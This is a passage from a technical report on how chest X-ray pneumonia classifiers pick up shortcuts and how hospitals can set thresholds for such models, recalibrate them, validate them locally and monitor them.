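Both findings can therefore be true. Boxes can improve a model by giving it more information about what the disease looks like, regardless of how its maps change. A penalty on attention makes some pixels less useful without adding examples of disease, so it helps when the shortcut lies in those pixels.

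Viviano and colleagues tested penalties for attention outside a chosen region, using artificial images. The task was to tell one cross from two, and during training a small square in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer. All the penalties moved the saliency maps away from the square and improved accuracy, because the square was in a definite place outside the region. But in chest X-rays, the difference between an AP and a PA film is visible in the size of the heart, the position of the shoulder blades and the shape of the lungs, so much of it remains inside any useful region.

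### Guided attention in 2026

Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, describe Locus, a milder penalty that doesn't require hand-drawn masks. A general segmentation program outlines the lungs in response to a text prompt. During training, Locus averages the Grad-CAM values inside the outline (A_in) and outside it (A_out), and adds this to the loss:

λ · max(0, A_out − A_in)

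If the map averages 0.3 inside the mask and 0.5 outside it, and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.02. The penalty is zero when the average inside is at least as high as the average outside, so the classifier can still use some context. Rough mask outlines matter less than they would if the map had to match the mask exactly.

Locus's penalty is zero whenever a map's enrichment, the measure Chapagai and colleagues used, is 1 or more. Their DenseNet's maps were typically well above 1, so Locus might rarely affect such a network. It would have more to correct in their transformer, whose pneumonia maps were typically below 1.

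On the Guangzhou children's films, Locus raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.2% with a ResNet, and by 1.1 to 1.6 points with two other designs. Blacking out everything but the lungs added 0 to 0.6 points. The usual test set has 624 films, so the largest gain is about 14 more films classified correctly, and the results have no error bars. On NIH films, the gains from Locus were 2 to 8 points. Locus kept its lead when the researchers blurred the test films and changed their noise, brightness and contrast. They did not test it at another hospital, so its effect on accuracy at new hospitals is unknown.

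In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that poor masks can make a classifier perform worse. On six of eight sets of photographs, guiding attention with outlines from a general segmentation program lowered accuracy compared with no guidance, although the AUC fell on only four. Their method, ALIGN, trains a second network to draw the mask. The classifier's confidence in the correct label should be high when only the area inside the mask is visible, and low when only the area outside it is. The classifier's heat map then has to match the mask.

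ALIGN improved average accuracy under distribution shift, but it was tested on photographs of animals and objects. In 12 tests on a collection that had supplied no training images, it was the best of five methods in eight and worse than ordinary training in four. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. This gain may not carry over to X-rays, because ALIGN's mask highlights whatever helps the classifier predict the label and uses no anatomical information. If a side marker predicts pneumonia in the training X-rays, the mask may highlight the marker, and ALIGN would then make the model rely on it more.

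None of this 2026 work shows that guided attention makes a pneumonia model more accurate at a new hospital. The maps are little help in judging whether it does. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), for example, a DenseNet produced the same lung-centered maps when it falsely reported a collapsed lung as when it correctly reported one.

### When restriction is worth its cost

Restricting the model to the lungs makes most sense when developers have found a shortcut in a specific place outside them, such as printed text or a side marker. A fixed crop that leaves a wide margin around the lungs, or a black patch over the same corners of every film, is easy to apply and unlikely to remove signs of pneumonia. If the shortcut is scanner grain, contrast or the view, developers should instead weight or balance the training films to correct its link with pneumonia.

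A loose mask is usually better than a tight one. It barely reduced performance in Miao and colleagues' experiment, and it keeps more of the fluid and diseased lung that an outline of the lungs can miss. A tight mask is mainly useful for testing a model.

Training with boxes drawn by radiologists has given the best results for pneumonia at other hospitals, but drawing them takes a lot of time. A developer can start with boxes on a few thousand films and train two networks of the same design and input size, one with the boxes and one with only the labels. If the boxes don't improve results at another hospital, there is little reason to pay for more.

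An attention penalty is worth trying when the link between the shortcut and the label is strong and likely to change. To see whether the penalty helps, developers need some tuning films in which the link is absent or different. They should also report the AUC on films without the link, where ActDiff lowered it by 0.16.

Each of these methods is best judged by training restricted and unrestricted models several times on the same films, then comparing them at a hospital whose data weren't used for tuning. A small drop in internal AUC isn't a reason to reject the restricted model, since the unrestricted model may have gained those points from the shortcut. But if the restricted model also does worse at the new hospital, better-looking heat maps don't justify keeping it.

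## Setting thresholds, approving and monitoring the model at a new hospital

A hospital that wants to use a model has to choose a threshold, check the model on its own patients and keep checking it, no matter how developers trained it. A threshold that worked at the training hospital can fail at a new one even if the model ranks patients just as well there.

### What an error costs the patient

If the model misses a case of pneumonia and the doctor trusts the result, treatment may start too late. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and the doctor may stop looking for the real cause, such as heart failure or cancer. *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level* says that ruling out pneumonia by X-ray spares children unnecessary antibiotics. It also cites recommendations to give antibiotics to every child whose X-ray confirms pneumonia, because the X-ray rarely shows whether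 bacteria or a virus caused it. Under these recommendations, a false alarm can lead directly to a prescription.

Suppose the model gives a patient a probability p of pneumonia. An alert is worthwhile if the expected harm of staying silent, p × (cost of a miss), is greater than the expected harm of an alert, (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The threshold is therefore

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

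If doctors judge a miss to be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / 10, or 10%. These harms depend on how the hospital uses the model. A miss does less harm if a radiologist reads every film within the hour than if films wait until morning. The formula works only if p is a true probability for this hospital's patients, and a change in prevalence usually makes p inaccurate.

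### The same model at three prevalences

Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied covered about the same range. Doctors who see 12 false alarms for every real case will probably start to ignore the alerts, so a hospital with few cases usually needs a higher threshold on the model's original score.

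If developers know both prevalences, they can correct each probability. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give the standard formula:

new p = a · p / (a · p + b · (1 − p))

Here a is the new prevalence divided by the old one, and b is the new share of healthy patients divided by the old one. Suppose a clinic with a prevalence of 1% uses a model from a hospital with a prevalence of 30%, and the model gives a patient a score of 0.60. Then a = 0.01 / 0.30 = 0.033 and b = 0.99 / 0.70 = 1.414, and the corrected probability is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.566) = 3.4%. With a threshold of 10%, which corresponds to an original score of 0.825, the clinic would not report this patient.

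The correction is valid if the model was calibrated at the old hospital and only the prevalence has changed. A new scanner, milder cases or a different labelling rule breaks the second condition. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks patients within a hospital, so it can't improve the AUC there.

### Thresholds that failed at Stanford and Hanoi

In their November 2026 study, Chapagai and colleagues chose thresholds on NIH films and applied them unchanged at Stanford and in Hanoi. Both networks, a DenseNet and a transformer, still ranked patients well. Over the eight findings that NIH and Stanford share, the DenseNet's average AUC was 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. Over the ten findings they could compare between NIH and Hanoi, its average AUC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the Hanoi labels are more accurate. The transformer's results were similar.

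Sensitivity changed far more:

| Network and finding | Test site | Sensitivity at NIH | Sensitivity at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, edema | Stanford | 42% | 1% |
| DenseNet, enlarged heart | Stanford | 41% | 14% |
| Transformer, atelectasis | Stanford | 50% | 70% |
| Transformer, fibrosis (scarring of the lung) | Hanoi | 20% | 45% |

The DenseNet found edema on only 1 of 121 Stanford films that showed it, although its AUC for edema there was 0.83. Prevalence alone can't change sensitivity, so the scores of patients with edema must have fallen relative to the threshold, either because their films looked different or because the label covered different patients. A hospital in this position needs to set a new threshold using its own labelled films.

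For pneumonia, the AUC at NIH was 0.785 for the DenseNet and 0.780 for the transformer. The study shows sensitivity for pneumonia only in a chart, but its counts set an upper limit. In Hanoi, 246 of 3,000 films showed pneumonia, and the DenseNet reported it on 26. Even if all 26 reports were correct, the network missed 89% of the cases. The transformer reported it on 54 and missed at least 78%. Pneumonia was more than six times as common in the Hanoi films as in the NIH ones, yet both networks reported it only about half as often in Hanoi. The Stanford films included just 19 with pneumonia, too few for a precise estimate.

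Chapagai and colleagues also looked for signs that a particular alert is wrong. The most reliable was the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. Its AUC for separating correct alerts from false ones was between 0.61 and 0.69, which is modest but better than anything they got from heat maps. When they kept only the more confident half of the DenseNet's alerts in Hanoi, the share that were false fell from 57% to 42%. But by the published counts, this would also discard about 168 of 504 correct alerts. Low confidence is therefore a better reason to prioritize an alert for a radiologist's review than to delete it.

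### Adapting to the new hospital with unlabelled films

A hospital may not know its prevalence, but it can estimate it from unlabelled films:

1. Start with the prevalence at the training hospital.
2. Correct every film's probability to the current estimate of prevalence.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

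Suppose pneumonia prevalence is 50% at a model's original hospital, where the model gives every film a well-calibrated score of either 0.8 or 0.2. At the new hospital, 30% of films score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2. The average score is 38%, which becomes the second estimate of prevalence. The next two estimates are 31% and 26%, and they eventually converge to 17%. This is the only prevalence at which a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would give 30% of films the higher score.

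In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) extend this method, called test-time label-shift adaptation, to account for a nuisance such as the patient's sex. For each film, their model gives a probability for every combination of label and nuisance, such as a man with the disease. The program estimates how common each combination is at the new hospital, multiplies its probability by its share there divided by its share in training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then adds the probabilities of the combinations that include the disease to get the final probability of disease.

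They tested it on CheXpert films, with fluid around the lung as the disease and sex as the nuisance variable. The two were strongly linked in the training data, and the link in the 21 test sets ranged from the same direction to the opposite one. The performance of the ordinarily trained model got steadily worse as the link changed, while models trained to ignore sex had a nearly constant AUC. The adapted model did about as well as these when sex and disease were unrelated, and better when they were related in either direction, because it could use the link in each test set.

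This is a good argument against always discarding the nuisance, but the test conditions favored the method. The researchers made all 21 mixes from films of one hospital, so films with the same label and sex looked alike by design, which they wouldn't at a second hospital with another scanner. The model also needs well-calibrated probabilities and training data in which the nuisance is recorded. Without a calibration step, the AUC was lower and the estimated mix was less useful.

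Adaptation can also harm small groups. In a test on photographs of celebrities, it raised accuracy in two of four groups and lowered it in the other two, in one case from 85% to 51%. A hospital that adapts a model in this way should check sensitivity separately for each group of patients.

### Calibrating patients with and without the shortcut separately

Kina and Petersen observe that ordinary training calibrates a model to the prevalence in each group. If 75% of training patients with a chest drain and 25% of those without a drain have a collapsed lung, the model learns these rates as starting points. Where drains and collapsed lungs are unrelated, its scores are too high for patients with drains and too low for those without.

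Their simplest remedy is to recalibrate the scores of patients with and without drains separately, without changing the network. They weight the validation films so that both groups have the same prevalence. In the example, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain and a score of 0.25 for a patient without one would both become 0.5, because both scores reflect only whether the patient has a drain.

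A test of this in September 2026 used CheXpert films. In each row, the first AUC compares sick patients who have drains with healthy patients who don't, and the second compares sick patients without drains with healthy patients who have them.

| Network | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 and 0.226 | 0.73 and 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP (large pretrained model) | 0.893 and 0.568 | 0.757 and 0.874 |
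| MedImageInsight (large pretrained model) | 0.898 and 0.642 | 0.730 and 0.893 |

The DenseNet's scores evidently still reflected signs of a collapsed lung, although the drain had dominated them. For the two pretrained models, the second AUC was higher than the first, which suggests that recalibration overcorrected and that a drain now lowered the score for a collapsed lung. The test set had only 100 films, so the AUCs are imprecise. The study did not cover pneumonia or test a model trained at one hospital on films from another.

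To use the method, a hospital has to know which group each new patient belongs to. The image file often records whether the X-ray machine was portable or fixed, but a person or program has to check the image for drains. The method also discards the link between group and disease even where that link is real and useful, whereas Sun and colleagues try to update it.

| Adjustment | What the hospital must supply | When it fails |
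|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Its own prevalence | Films of sick or healthy patients look different |
| Label-shift adaptation | Unlabelled films | Films with the same label and nuisance look different |
| Calibration by group | The group of every new patient | The groups are unknown, or an unrecorded shortcut matters more |
| New local threshold | Labelled films | There are too few cases |

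### Choosing between models without local labels

Developers sometimes have to choose a model before the new hospital has labelled any films. The best substitute for testing on its films is to hold out each training hospital in turn, test the models there, and choose the model whose worst result is best. The worst result matters because an average over hospitals can hide a failure at one of them.

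If developers suspect a particular shortcut, they can also compare models on films that follow the pattern and films that break it. Kina and Petersen combine the two AUCs into a harmonic mean:

2 / (1 / AUC on films that follow the pattern + 1 / AUC on films that break it)

For the ordinary DenseNet, the harmonic mean is 2 / (1 / 0.995 + 1 / 0.226) = 0.37, whereas the plain average is 0.61. The harmonic mean is lower because a high score on one group can't compensate for a very low score on the other. After recalibration it rises to 0.73. However, selecting models by the harmonic mean did not always help. Recalibrated MedSigLIP reached 0.81 when the researchers selected it by its ordinary loss, but 0.76 when they used the harmonic mean.

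Unlabelled films from the new hospital can rule out a model but can't prove that it works. If doctors there diagnose pneumonia in about 8% of patients and the model predicts it in 1%, as the DenseNet did in Hanoi, something is wrong. But a model that predicts pneumonia in 8% may be picking the wrong patients. High average confidence doesn't show that the model works either, because its wrong predictions can have high confidence on films from an unfamiliar scanner.

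### How many local films a hospital needs

The number of sick patients in the local sample determines how precisely it measures sensitivity. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval is the Wilson interval. With n sick patients, of whom the model finds a share s, it is

[ s + z² / 2n ± z · √( s(1 − s) / n + z² / 4n² ) ] / (1 + z² / n), where z = 1.96

If the model finds 40 of 50 patients with pneumonia, s is 0.8 and the interval is (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or 67% to 89%. The hospital can't rule out that the model misses nearly a third of cases. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, with s still at 0.8.

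| Sick patients in the sample | 95% interval for sensitivity | Films needed at 30% prevalence | At 8% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 67 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 167 | 625 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 667 | 2,500 | 20,000 |

A hospital with few cases can save work by taking all the patients with pneumonia from a longer period and a random sample of those without it. Sensitivity and specificity remain valid if nobody used the model's score to choose the X-rays. Because pneumonia is overrepresented in this sample, the hospital has to recalculate the share of alerts that are correct using its real prevalence.

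A hospital needs separate films for setting the threshold and testing it. With 400 sick patients, it can use half for each. If the model will be used with both portable and fixed X-ray machines, the hospital needs enough cases from each type.

### Commercial products in use

Recent evaluations of commercial software mostly test for consolidation or opacity rather than pneumonia. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, a product approved for sale in the EU, at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50 on 940 adults at three Turkish hospitals and one in Bulgaria. A finding counted as present if CT confirmed it and radiologists could see it on the X-ray.

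| Consolidation or opacity | All hospitals | Lowest and highest hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 18.3% | 4.7% and 27.8% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 43% and 86% |
| Specificity | 82% | 73% and 92% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 49% | 7% and 72% |

The published ranges imply that the hospital with the lowest prevalence also had the lowest sensitivity and specificity. The software found about 6 of the 14 cases there and raised about 77 false alarms, so only 7% of its alerts were correct. Low prevalence explains only part of this, because 17% would have been correct with the overall sensitivity and specificity. Fourteen cases are too few to establish the sensitivity at that hospital, and sensitivity did not differ statistically significantly between hospitals, but the high number of false alarms is clear.

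The interval for overall sensitivity is 71% to 83%, based on 172 cases. All the patients had needed a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than the average X-ray patient, and the share of correct alerts would be lower in ordinary use.

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two unnamed products on 1,707 films from Ankara. For a broad category that included consolidation, edema and atelectasis, specificity fell from 94.8% on PA films to 82.1% on portable AP films for one product, and from 94.4% to 86.1% for the other. An intensive care unit that relies on portable films should therefore expect more false alarms than the hospital-wide specificity suggests.

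The researchers in both studies had to use the default thresholds. Basar and colleagues received only yes-or-no results, and Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues couldn't get scores and adjustable thresholds for both products. Without scores, a hospital can't correct for prevalence or choose its own threshold, so it should ask for them before buying.

A Brazilian system described in *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* had an AUC of 0.92 for consolidation in an external test, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. If 5% of films showed consolidation, only about one in seven of its alerts would be correct. That rate may be good enough to decide which films a radiologist reads first, but not to decide who gets antibiotics.

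Products approved for sale can differ widely in performance. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a study that tested how well seven products detected lung cancer in the same 5,235 patients. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. All seven had the CE mark that the EU requires (*Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection*, Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026).

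### What regulators require

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to support their claims with a clinical evaluation and to collect data on the device's performance while it is on the market. It doesn't require a separate test at every hospital that buys the software. The AI Act of 2024 also requires training and test data to suit the setting where the system is meant to work, and organisations using a high-risk system to monitor it and tell the provider about risks. These duties had not yet taken effect for medical devices in December 2026.

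In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the manufacturer's evidence for a stated use, but it does not generally require hospitals to test the software on their own patients before using it. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. If the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes, including how it will test them, the manufacturer can update the model within that plan without a new application.

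None of these rules specifies a test of whether a pneumonia model relies on the lungs. A manufacturer can meet them with good results on suitable patients, even if some of the model's accuracy comes from tubes or scanner traces. A hospital that wants masking or border-swap results has to request them, ideally in the purchase contract.

### Monitoring, and what the alert rate can miss

The number of alerts is the easiest measure to monitor, since counting them requires no labels. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 films a month, 5% of them from patients with pneumonia, and the model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity there. The hospital should expect 40 correct and 95 false alerts a month, or 135 in total. Chance alone will rarely move the total by more than three standard deviations, which here means below 103 or above 167.

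A count outside these limits is worth investigating, although a bad flu season can also cause one. A count inside them is only weak evidence that the model still works. If sensitivity halved to 40%, the model would miss 20 more patients a month, but the count would fall only to 115. The hospital therefore also needs labels. It can list the patients whom doctors diagnosed with pneumonia and count how many of them the model reported, and it can have a radiologist check a random sample of alerts for false alarms. People who haven't seen the model's result should label some of these patients, because the result may influence the diagnosis.

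New equipment is a reason to retest the model immediately. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from one model of Fujifilm machine at a Spanish hospital, then tested the effects of changing the hospital and the machine separately.

| Test films | Loss of AUC compared with the internal test |
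|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 0.335 |

On the General Electric films, the classifier did no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the response function, which converts X-ray dose into pixel values and is linear on the General Electric machine but logarithmic on the other two. With one machine of each kind and 94 films per test, they can't rule out other differences between the machines. Whatever the cause, a hospital that replaces its scanner faces the same risk, even if its patients and the prevalence of pneumonia stay the same.

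### A checklist for the hospital

Before approval:

- Write down which patients the model is for, what doctors will do after an alert, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity.
- Ask the developer for the names of the training hospitals, the labelling rule, the results for each external hospital, and the results of masking and border-swap tests. Ask for access to the scores and the threshold.
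- Run the model on local films for several weeks without showing the results to doctors.
- Set the threshold on one group of local patients and test it on another. Report confidence intervals, separately for portable and fixed machines and for each major age group.
- Approve the model only for groups in which the lower ends of the intervals meet the minimum. If there are too few cases to tell, keep collecting them.

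During use:

- Count alerts every month for each machine and department.
- Check sensitivity and false alarms against fresh labels at least every quarter, and pool several quarters if cases are rare.
- Repeat the local test after any change of scanner, image-processing software or model version, and after a change in which patients the hospital X-rays.
- Record the model version and threshold with every result, so that staff can trace affected patients later.

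Reasons to switch the model off:

- The upper end of the interval for sensitivity or specificity falls below the minimum.
- A new machine or update has gone into use and nobody has tested the model with it.
- An edited film or a border swap shows that a marker, tube or label can reverse diagnoses at this hospital.
- The alert count moves outside its limits and staff can't explain why within a time that the hospital has fixed in advance.

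One named person should have the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a committee. After a shutdown, the hospital should tell the manufacturer and review the films the model has scored since its last successful check, starting with those of patients it cleared who later returned.
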